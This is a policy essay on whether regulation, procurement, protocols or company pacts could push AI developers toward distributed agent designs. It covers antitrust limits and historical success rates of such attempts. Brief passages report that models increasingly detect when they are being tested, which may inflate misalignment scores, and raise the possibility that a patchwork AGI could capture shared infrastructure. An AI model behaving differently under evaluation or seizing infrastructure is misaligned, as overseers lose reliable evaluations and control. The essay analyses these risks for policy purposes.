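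Pushing developers toward smaller models might not make systems safer. Larger models did better in Anthropic's automated tests, where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour: Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Kaplan cautions that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so part of the improvement may not be real. Still, the scores don't support the idea that a team of smaller models would start with better-behaved members.

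If a network under the cap became as capable as the forbidden model, the cap would also have failed at its main purpose. The companies could prevent this by testing the complete system, which Kaplan's preferred capability score would allow. A network and a single model with the same score would then face the same limit, so the cap would give developers no reason to build the network. A cap therefore encourages networks mainly to the extent that it fails to limit their combined capability.

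OpenAI's condition for passing the first limit gives distributed designs a better opening. If developers had to show that they could monitor a system, a team of agents with logged messages and narrow permissions might qualify earlier than one large model, so its developer could move ahead sooner. The condition would have to cover the whole team, because each agent would still do some reasoning that isn't logged. Developers would also need evidence that their monitors catch more faults in a team than in a single model, and the tests by Srinivasan and colleagues give some reason to doubt that they do.

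## Who would have to act together

A company that switched to distributed designs on its own would pay for the change while its rivals kept selling stronger single models. Similarly, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects that a pause by one developer would mainly change which developer leads. How many others would have to join depends on which lever is used.

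| Lever | Smallest group likely to be enough | What its members gain | What they risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Congress and the president, or the EU's lawmakers for products sold in Europe | Some control over a danger to their citizens | Slower progress, or products that companies withhold |
| Procurement | One agency for its own system; many large customers for developers' standard products | Narrower permissions and replaceable suppliers | Higher prices and fewer bidders |
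| Interoperability rules | One regulator with power over a dominant company | More choice for users | Court cases and new security problems |
| Protocols | Two or three large developers and a neutral host | Easy connection to everyone else | A weaker hold on their customers |
| Company commitments | Every developer at the frontier | A safer industry | Customers lost to anyone who stays out |

The US government could do the most alone, because most leading developers are American. But Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Tam notes in *United States* that Congress had several bipartisan bills on audits and shutdown mechanisms in November, none of them yet law. States have gone further. Illinois, for example, will require annual independent audits from 2028. The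 EU is more willing to regulate, but it has few leading developers and could lose access to new products, as it did with Apple's Siri AI.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google could change many designs without a treaty or a law, because customers build agents with their cloud tools. If those tools gave every agent narrow permissions by default, many customers would probably keep the setting. The cloud companies would also sell more computing, since teams of agents usually use more of it, but customers annoyed by the limits might move to another cloud. Nvidia would gain from the extra computing too, but it can't easily tell how a customer divides a system among its chips.

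A standards body gains members and influence when companies adopt its standards, but it cannot make them comply. Makers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, could sell specialist models in a distributed market. But they would lose sales under a ceiling that excluded their strongest models, so they have good reason to stay out of an agreement that imposed one.

### Two games with five developers

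Suppose five developers must each decide whether to adopt a distributed design. Assume that each adoption lowers the adopter's payoff by 1 but also makes the industry safer, which raises every developer's payoff by 0.5, including the adopter's. If k developers adopt, each adopter gets 0.5k − 1 and each holdout gets 0.5k.

If all five developers adopt, each gains 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, compared with zero if none do. But a developer that drops out while the other four continue gets 4 × 0.5 = 2.0. Refusing is always better by 0.5, whatever the others do, so each developer will refuse unless someone pays it more than 0.5 to adopt or fines it more than 0.5 for refusing.

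Now suppose the developers are deciding whether to adopt a protocol. As before, adopting lowers a developer's payoff by 1, but it also adds 0.4 for every other developer that uses the protocol. A developer that holds out gains nothing. An adopter therefore has a net loss of 0.2 if two others use the protocol and a net gain of 0.2 if three do. The table shows the advantage of adopting over holding out in both games.

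| Others that have adopted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed design | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Protocol | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The protocol can fail because no developer wants to adopt it first. Once four developers have adopted it, the fifth wants to join and none of the others wants to leave. A government could pay three developers a little over 0.2 each to adopt it together, and then stop paying. It would have to keep paying for the distributed design for as long as that design cost more. MCP resembles the protocol game, although the makers of tools and databases mattered as well as the model developers.

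Unlike a company that leaves a protocol and loses its own connections, a company that drops a costly safety measure keeps most of the safety its rivals pay for. Felstead quotes a paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues that describes competition over AI safety as this kind of collective action problem. He gives the example of a 2023 letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused.

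One way out of the first game is for developers to agree that the commitment binds nobody unless all five join and that it ends if anyone leaves. A developer that dropped out would then get zero instead of 2.0, so it would stay and collect 1.5. Anthropic has made a promise of this kind, saying it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

Repeating the choice can have a similar effect. If the developers choose again every year, and the others stop adopting after anyone cheats, the cheater gets 2.0 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is at least as good for any developer that values each year's gains at least a quarter as much as the previous year's. This works only if the others can detect cheating, and a company that thought one year's lead would be permanent might cheat anyway.

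Customers and employees can also provide the incentive, through the pressure on rivals described earlier. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it works best when the leading company sets the example. He admits that a company working to stay in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

### What competitors may agree on

An all-or-nothing pact with inspections might solve the first game, but it would be legally risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing benefits to competition against harm. But they condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons for them, and Felstead thinks a court might treat a joint pause as such an agreement.

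Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead also points out that the inspections and penalties that make a pact effective help prove that the companies made one. He thinks a scheme would be easier to defend if each developer signed separately with the same auditor, who would test models and trigger pauses. Even then, one company's failed test would hold back another's product.

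A pact on architecture could be fairly safe or very risky under antitrust law, depending on its terms. An agreement to use one message format would resemble ordinary standard-setting, which often helps customers by letting products work together. An agreement never to sell a model above a capability ceiling would keep a better product off the market, much like an agreement to limit output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* similarly distinguishes joint investment in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, from a joint decision to slow down.

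European law adds a further risk. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports a senior Commission official as saying that EU authorities can act against competitors who exchange information or coordinate their conduct, even without a formal agreement. The official was discussing pricing algorithms, but AI companies would have to consider the same rules.

### The lawsuit and the waiver

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) asked developers in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported him the same day.

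On 18 September, four subscribers sued all four companies in federal court in California (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They allege that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would have forced them to, and that this makes paid subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide. Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). That may be a weakness, because executives can endorse an idea without promising to act on it.

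The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal*, 2026). SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, 2026). The judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, 16 November 2026). The judge did not decide in that ruling whether the companies had made an illegal agreement.

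Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI could begin without waiting for an exemption or legislation. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, later took the same view of the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The two positions are compatible if they concern different activities. Companies can probably share test methods under current law, but a joint limit on the pace or design of their models is much harder to defend.

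AI companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Officials have been sceptical. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law leaves enough room for safety work and has offered to meet any developer with a concern. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies also fear that a waiver would strengthen the largest firms (PYMNTS, *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*).

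The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports antitrust experts' answers to a question about developers who agree to slow or coordinate the release of new abilities. Most considered an antitrust exemption unnecessary and opposed it, but they welcomed guidance from the agencies, such as letters reviewing a specific plan in advance. One worried that letting agencies weigh safety against lost competition could invite many other excuses for collusion. Another would accept either an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination.

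Companies have had little general guidance on collaborating with competitors since late 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines. The agencies asked in February 2026 what should replace them, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). The International Center for Law & Economics cites a 2025 evaluation in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models but included only those already on sale. An analysis the center quotes suggests that antitrust concerns may discourage companies from testing unreleased models together.

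Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrower exemption, and Bloomberg reported in September that it had become part of the annual defence bill. The exemption would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. As described, it would not protect an agreement about how to build a system.

### How far a standards body is protected

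One of the Chamber's experts suggested working through a standards body, which already has some protection under American antitrust law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, as amended in 2004, requires courts to apply the rule of reason to such a body's standards work. If the body has notified the Justice Department and the FTC in time, a plaintiff who wins against it can recover only actual damages, instead of the triple damages antitrust law normally allows.

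This protection has two large gaps for a pact on distributed designs. It covers the body but not the companies that take part in it, so a plaintiff could still sue the developers for triple damages. It also excludes agreements to fix prices or divide markets. Holland & Knight calls the Act's protection partial. It suggests that developers involve the government and that they may need new legislation.

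The Act also protects only bodies with open procedures, a balance of interests, a right of appeal and decisions by consensus. These conditions make it harder for a few large companies to write a standard that excludes competitors, but similar procedures slowed OSI. Five developers who wanted a quick private agreement would probably not qualify.

Government encouragement would not protect AI companies that act together from antitrust liability. The companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to meet regularly and set safety standards, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court ruled that officials' knowledge and tacit approval did not give oil companies immunity for raising prices together.

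The surest protection is a law that requires the conduct. Felstead notes that obeying a binding rule is plainly not a conspiracy, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear. A large enough fine would also remove the advantage of holding out in the first game. Amodei's November essay proposes five principles for legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself, but none concerns how developers divide a system's capability.

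### Chinese and open-weight developers

Developers elsewhere don't have to follow a law passed in one country or an agreement among American companies. This matters little for a protocol, and Huawei and Alibaba have joined the foundation that runs MCP and A2A because a shared protocol is useful to them too. It matters much more for a capability ceiling, because a developer outside the agreement can sell what its members have promised to withhold.

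The first game gives a rough idea of how much an outsider can weaken an agreement before it stops benefiting its members. If the outsider's systems cut the safety benefit of each adoption from 0.5 to 0.3, the five adopters still gain 5 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.5 each. At 0.2 they gain nothing, and below that they would do better to abandon the agreement together. They would reach that point sooner if the outsider also took their customers.

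How long the agreement lasts depends on how far behind the outsiders start. If they are eight months behind and the agreement slows its members to three quarters of their former pace, the gap closes by a quarter of a month every month, and the outsiders catch up after 32 months. If members slow to half pace, the outsiders catch up after 16 months. But outsiders may slow down too if they depend on the members' models, for example by training on their outputs. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei therefore combines his plan with limits on chip exports and measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation.

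Those measures make it harder to bring China into the agreement. According to Alberto, the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The Chinese government could gain by staying out while American companies slow down, though it would also be exposed to any accident that followed. The American and Chinese governments have moved towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. A hotline requires much less trust than a joint limit, because neither government has to inspect the other's data centres.

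Open weights cause a different problem, because once a developer has published a strong model, anyone can keep a copy and run it as a single agent with every permission switched on. The developer cannot recall the model or enforce a later promise about architecture. A law could still bind a European bank that downloaded the model, because inspectors can examine the bank's systems, but it would do little to stop a criminal group abroad. If the purpose of a distributed market is to keep strong, unrestricted agents out of dangerous hands, open-weight models could defeat much of that purpose even if the commercial market stays largely distributed.

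A ban on publishing strong weights would close some of this gap, but it would also remove a source of competition. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, argues that heavy regulation would protect Anthropic from newcomers and that open-source models may be the company's greatest long-term competitors. Small companies would also lose models they could build specialists on, so the ban could leave a distributed market with fewer independent owners.

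### Who runs the shared parts

Even a willing group of developers would need someone to register agents, run gateways and check compliance. Suppose they set up one identity register, and every customer's gateway rejects unlisted agents. The register's operator could shut out a competitor by deleting its agents, or delay a new company's application until the company ran out of money. The operator might also learn which companies do business with one another. A government that controlled the register could use it against its critics.

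Tomašev and colleagues add that a patchwork AGI might capture this infrastructure. They want several independent organisations to have the power to investigate and intervene, and suggest taxing excessive accumulation of computing power. They also favour "regulatory markets", in which licensed private auditors and insurers compete to check that agents meet public safety goals.

Competition among auditors reduces dependence on any one of them, but developers may choose the most lenient. Money can also compromise an auditor. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, which gives Accenture a strong reason to keep Anthropic happy. A public body could weaken that incentive by collecting a fee from every developer and choosing the auditors itself, but it would also need protection from capture.

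Websites already prove their identity through a less centralised system. Many organisations can issue the certificates, and browsers accept them from any issuer on their lists. No single issuer can keep a site off the web, but a careless one can put any site's users at risk. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, and created false certificates for Google and other sites. Browser makers stopped trusting the company, and it went bankrupt within weeks. Google's Chrome browser now requires issuers to record new certificates in public logs, so that site owners can spot false ones.

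A register of AI agents could work the same way, with several issuers and a public log. Customers could require agents that handle payments or medical records to have certificates from two issuers. An attacker would then have to deceive both, but either issuer could block an honest agent by refusing to certify it.

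## What the cases have in common, and what success rate they support

Even a group large enough to act may fail to change what an industry builds. The historical cases give a rough idea of how often such attempts succeed and what the successful ones had in common.

### How to count a case

An attempt counts here if a government or an organised group of buyers pushed an industry towards a particular technical design or result at least five years ago. *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008) studied eight network protocols and concluded that it takes 5 to 10 years to tell whether an average protocol has failed. The five-year rule excludes the WhatsApp and Android orders, MCP, A2A and every AI company's promises. Two older attempts have no usable result, because nobody counts the total number of people using the EU's bank-data rules and the modular weapon programmes reported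 their own compliance.

The entries in the table follow these rules:

- Compliance is "yes" if most of those covered did what the rule or programme asked, even if they did it late. It is "partly" if many bought the product without using it or ignored the rule.
- The wider market followed if large numbers of customers or companies that were free to refuse took up the design.
- The years run from the order, agreement or first purchase until wide use, withdrawal or replacement.
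- A good design did its main job at an acceptable cost.
- An asterisk marks an answer that the evidence leaves in dispute.

| Attempt | Lever | Target | Complied? | Wider market followed? | Years | Good design? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP/IP switch, 1983 | Network owner's order | Research contractors | Yes | Yes* | 12 | Yes* |
| OSI, 1988 | Procurement | Federal agencies | Partly | No | 7 | No |
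| Ada, 1983 | Procurement | Defence software | Partly | No | 14 | Yes* |
| Orange Book, B2 and above, 1983 | Procurement | Computer makers | No | No | 16 | No* |
| "C2 by '92", 1987 | Procurement | Computer makers | Yes | Yes* | 7 | Yes* |
| Light-water reactors, 1954 | Procurement and subsidy | The Navy, then electricity companies | Yes | Yes | 12 | Yes* |
| British AGR, 1965 | Procurement | State electricity industry | Yes | No | 14 | No* |
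| GSM, 1987 | Joint purchasing and reserved frequencies | Phone operators | Yes | Yes | 5 | Yes |
| British open banking, 2017 | Interoperability rule | Nine banks | Yes | Yes | 8 | Yes |
| Car exhaust limits, 1970 | Outcome rule | Carmakers | Yes | Rule covered everyone | 11 | Yes |
| Power-station scrubbers, 1977 | Design rule | New coal-fired stations | Yes | No | 13 | Yes* |

The TCP/IP case has two caveats. Private start-ups may deserve more credit than ARPA for its spread, and the design had weak security. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, point out that it had no way to check where a packet came from, so attackers could impersonate a trusted computer. Vendors might have added the C2 features anyway, and rated products later withstood attacks no better than unrated ones. The dispute over light-water reactors is whether they beat a better design.

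Scrubbers are hard to classify. ITIF's *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018) treats them as a success because they turned out fairly cheap after the industry had predicted bankruptcies. But many older power stations chose low-sulphur coal instead when the law allowed it, so the wider market did not adopt scrubbers.

Scholars also disagree about GSM. *Multi-mode standardisation* (Wiegmann, de Vries and Blind, 2017), a review of research on how standards emerge, cites one study that gives the European Commission much of the credit and another that gives more to other factors. GSM has no asterisk because the operators' joint commitment counts as steering whichever study is right.

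### Three to six successes in eleven

Under a strict definition, an attempt succeeds if all three answers are "yes" without an asterisk. If the rule covered the whole market, only the other two answers have to meet that standard. GSM, open banking and the exhaust limits qualify, for a success rate of 3 of 11, or 27%. A lenient definition also accepts a disputed "yes", which adds TCP/IP, C2 and light water and raises the rate to 6 of 11, or 55%.

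With so few cases, the underlying success rate could be very different from either figure. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of rates that fit the count. If p is the observed share, n the number of cases and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the range is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For 3 successes in 11 cases, the interval is 0.332 ± 0.234, or about 10% to 57%. For 6 in 11, it is about 28% to 79%. Other reasonable ways of counting give results in much the same range. For example, dropping the two pollution rules and giving C2 no credit leaves 4 successes in 9 cases, with an interval of about 19% to 73%.

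Even these wide intervals overstate how much is known, because the formula assumes independent cases drawn at random. These cases are famous, and historians write about spectacular successes and expensive failures, while a purchasing rule that everyone ignored leaves few records. Several cases are also related. TCP/IP's success helped cause OSI's failure, and light water's lead made the British reactor harder to sell. The two Orange Book programmes used the same criteria, and both pollution rules belonged to the Clean Air Act. Counting each of those four pairs as one observation leaves seven, and the lenient interval widens to about 23% to 83%.

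Another problem is that none of the 11 attempts tried to divide one product's capability among limited parts. GSM and open banking come closest, since they made companies connect to equipment or apps they didn't control, but neither limited what any part could do. Company commitments are all too recent to count.

The time taken is a little more informative than the success rate. The six successes took 5 to 12 years, while AI developers release new models every few months.

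### What larger samples add

No systematic study appears to have measured how often governments succeed in imposing a technical design. *Standards adoption* (Van de Kaa, 2023) collected 18 factors that affect whether people adopt a standard, but found little research on the question. *Regulation and Innovation* (Innovation and Research Caucus, 2025), a British evidence review, found that most studies cover well-established sectors and look at one type of regulation at a time.

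The best available sample concerns voluntary internet standards. *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021) used 251 standards from 1983 to 2011 that experts had labelled as widely deployed or not. About 61% of them, roughly 153, were widely deployed. This share is calculated here from the paper's F1 score for a program that labels every standard "deployed". Such a program identifies every success, and a share p of its labels are correct, so its F1 score, which combines those two rates, is 2p/(1 + p). The reported score was 0.757, which makes p about 0.61.

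That 61% is close to the lenient rate, but it was easier for the standards to succeed, because they had already got through drafting, where many proposals fail, and many of them extended something people already used. A government pushing a design that the industry doesn't want should expect a lower success rate.

McQuistin and colleagues also looked for features that predict success, and found that standards did better when they had no incumbent to displace and worse when their scope was unbounded. *A Statistical Exploration of Protocol Adoption*, an earlier analysis of about 250 internet standards, likewise found that protocols needing adoption across the whole internet had more difficulty. The best model in McQuistin and colleagues' 2021 paper, tested on 155 of those standards, would rank a deployed standard above an undeployed one about 84% of the time. A planner could not do as well,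 because some of the model's predictors, such as how often later standards cited a document, are available only after publication.

The most careful evidence on procurement comes from buildings. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) compared 26 Californian cities that required green designs for their own buildings with 180 similar cities that did not. Private developers in the 26 cities registered about 30% more buildings under LEED, the main green building standard, although no rule required them to. When the researchers compared trends before and after each policy began, the effect was statistically significant in neighbouring cities but not in the 26 cities themselves. They think the policies worked mainly by giving architects and contractors a reason to learn the standard, which made it easier for everyone else to use.

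Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying this result where the government buys a small share, the product brings few direct benefits, or standards are already mature. American governments paid for 26% of maintenance and repair construction. Their share of a leading AI developer's revenue is probably far smaller.

Studies of technology-forcing rules, which demand something the industry can't yet supply, are mostly collections of cases. McGarity (1994), in *Radical Technology-Forcing in Environmental Regulation*, examines three American attempts to remove a dangerous substance. The phase-outs of the pesticide mirex and of leaded petrol worked, but a court struck down the ban on asbestos. These three cases don't give a reliable success rate, particularly since McGarity supports such rules. ITIF adds a failure, California's 1990 requirement for zero-emission cars, which the state had to scale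 back because carmakers could not comply at a reasonable cost. ITIF's literature review lists 12 conditions that help regulation stimulate innovation.

Ashford, Ayers and Stone (1985), in *Using Regulation to Change the Market for Innovation*, consider a regulation's strictness the most important influence on innovation. They add that detailed design rules can spread the best existing technology quickly but may discourage new technology. This is a problem for a rule requiring distributed AI, because the limited, monitored kind is not yet a proven technology that a rule could spread.

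### Six conditions, and the cases against them

Six conditions might explain why some attempts succeeded. The next table shows how many of the six successes, by the lenient standard, and how many of the five failures met each condition.

| Condition | Successes (of 6) | Failures (of 5) | A case against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working products existed at the start | 3 | 1 | GSM had only prototypes |
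| The buyers or regulated firms made up much of the market | 4 | 1 | C2 spread from a small buyer |
| The rule had few exceptions | 3 | 2 | The exhaust limits survived repeated delays |
| Checking was cheap | 5 | 3 | Ada code was easy to recognise |
| Users wanted the result | 5 | 0 | Many drivers didn't want cleaner exhaust enough to pay for it |
| Action came before lock-in | 3 | 1 | Open banking changed an old industry |

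What users wanted separates the two groups best. If it made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 1.5% of the time. That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because testing six conditions makes a chance result more likely, and it is hard to judge what people wanted without being influenced by what they later chose. A stronger reason to take this condition seriously is Thaler and Aboba's point that a protocol spreads most easily when the people who have to install it are also the ones who benefit.

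The exhaust limits are the exception, because users' wishes matter less when a rule removes the alternative. McGarity describes drivers who damaged the nozzle restrictors in their fuel tanks so that they could use cheaper leaded petrol, which ruined the catalytic converters. The limits still worked because they applied to every new car, so buyers could not choose a dirtier one.

The same point helps explain why working products were not essential. All three strict successes began without a finished product, as did the replacement of mirex, a fire ant poison. When the Environmental Protection Agency agreed to phase out mirex over two years, the only other registered poison was also facing a ban, yet four companies applied to sell substitutes before the phase-out ended. Immature products hurt OSI and Ada much more, because agencies and programmers could keep using what they had. A government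 can therefore act before a new product is ready if it can stop people from using the old one and if engineers can reasonably expect to build the new one in time.

A large government share of the market helps, but it isn't enough. Wiegmann and colleagues expect public purchasing to work best in fields such as defence and medical care, where governments buy in quantity. Yet Ada started in defence and failed to spread. C2 spread from a similarly small base because it required only modest additions to standard products.

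Exceptions weakened OSI, Ada and the Orange Book, but a rule may need some flexibility to stay in force. Leaded petrol shows that a rule can survive some bad exceptions. Small refiners escaped the early limits, and new businesses called "blenders" formed to exploit the loophole. The agency still cut the limit to 0.1 grams of lead per gallon from 1986, and major refiners switched completely to unleaded petrol. The asbestos ban was stricter from the start, covering most commercial uses over seven years, and the court rejected it because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail.

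Compliance was often easy to check in the successes, but also in the failures. Easy checks help only if the government carries them out and acts on the results. An inspector could see at once whether a program was in Ada, but the Defense Department had no complete list of projects to check. C2 succeeded even though evaluations were slow and expensive.

Early action made the most difference when a design had to replace another one. GSM and light water both arrived before customers had committed to a design, while OSI arrived after TCP/IP. The late successes mostly added something to existing products. Banks kept their ledgers and built an interface, and carmakers kept their engines and attached a converter. Nikkhah, Dovrolis and Guérin (2015), in *Why didn't my (great!) protocol get adopted?*, found a similar difference among internet standards, where compatibility with older equipment was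 crucial for extensions and new versions but not for entirely new protocols.

Acting early can also cause problems. Wiegmann and colleagues report a study in which the prospect of a compulsory standard drew opponents into committees they would otherwise have ignored, which made agreement harder or impossible. The study also found that governments did better when they mediated and paid for the work, provided they started early enough.

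### Which conditions the AI levers meet now

In the next table, the rows for regulation, procurement and company commitments apply the conditions to a requirement that agents be limited and separately controlled. Interoperability rules and protocols cannot impose that requirement, so their rows apply the conditions only to open connections between agents and services.

| Lever | Working products | Much of the market | Few exceptions | Cheap checking | Users want it |
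|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | No | Yes | No rule yet | No | No |
| Procurement | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Interoperability rules | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Protocols | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Company commitments | No | Partly | No | No | No |

A law's strength, like that of the exhaust limits, is its reach: it could cover every developer selling in Europe or the United States. But inspectors would struggle to measure each agent's abilities, and most customers would have to pay more for a team of agents that often performs worse. The exhaust limits overcame similar resistance, though Congress had a measurable target and strong evidence that the pollution was harmful.

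Government buyers have too small a share of the market to steer AI design, except perhaps in classified work, and Memorandum 11 allows waivers. Procurement makes compliance easier to check, because an agency can write permissions into a contract and read the logs. Some agencies would also welcome suppliers they can replace.

Interoperability rules meet more of the conditions, partly because they require less. Assistants that could use an open phone already exist, and most European phones run Android. But Google may restrict several of the most useful features to certified assistants, and few WhatsApp users have shown interest in messaging people on other apps.

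Protocols meet the most conditions, because MCP and A2A already work, competitors support them, and developers want easier connections. Their safeguards meet far fewer, because operators decide which ones to use and outsiders can't easily check what they chose. Company commitments meet the fewest, and no leading developer has yet promised a distributed design.

Timing is mixed for all five levers because companies can replace models more easily than the tools and contracts around them. The protocols are settling especially fast. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers by February 2026, about 15 months after MCP launched, and note that the internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of hosts. They argue that security gets steadily harder to add as a protocol spreads, partly because a company gains little from a safer version until others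 adopt it too. A compulsory extension for passing on cancellations would face the same problem if it were introduced late.

Requiring narrow permissions and activity logs for ordinary agents would meet more of the conditions than requiring a distributed design. Developers know how to build both, an inspector can read a permission list, and many companies want better control of their agents. But a system with both features could still have nearly all its capability in one model.
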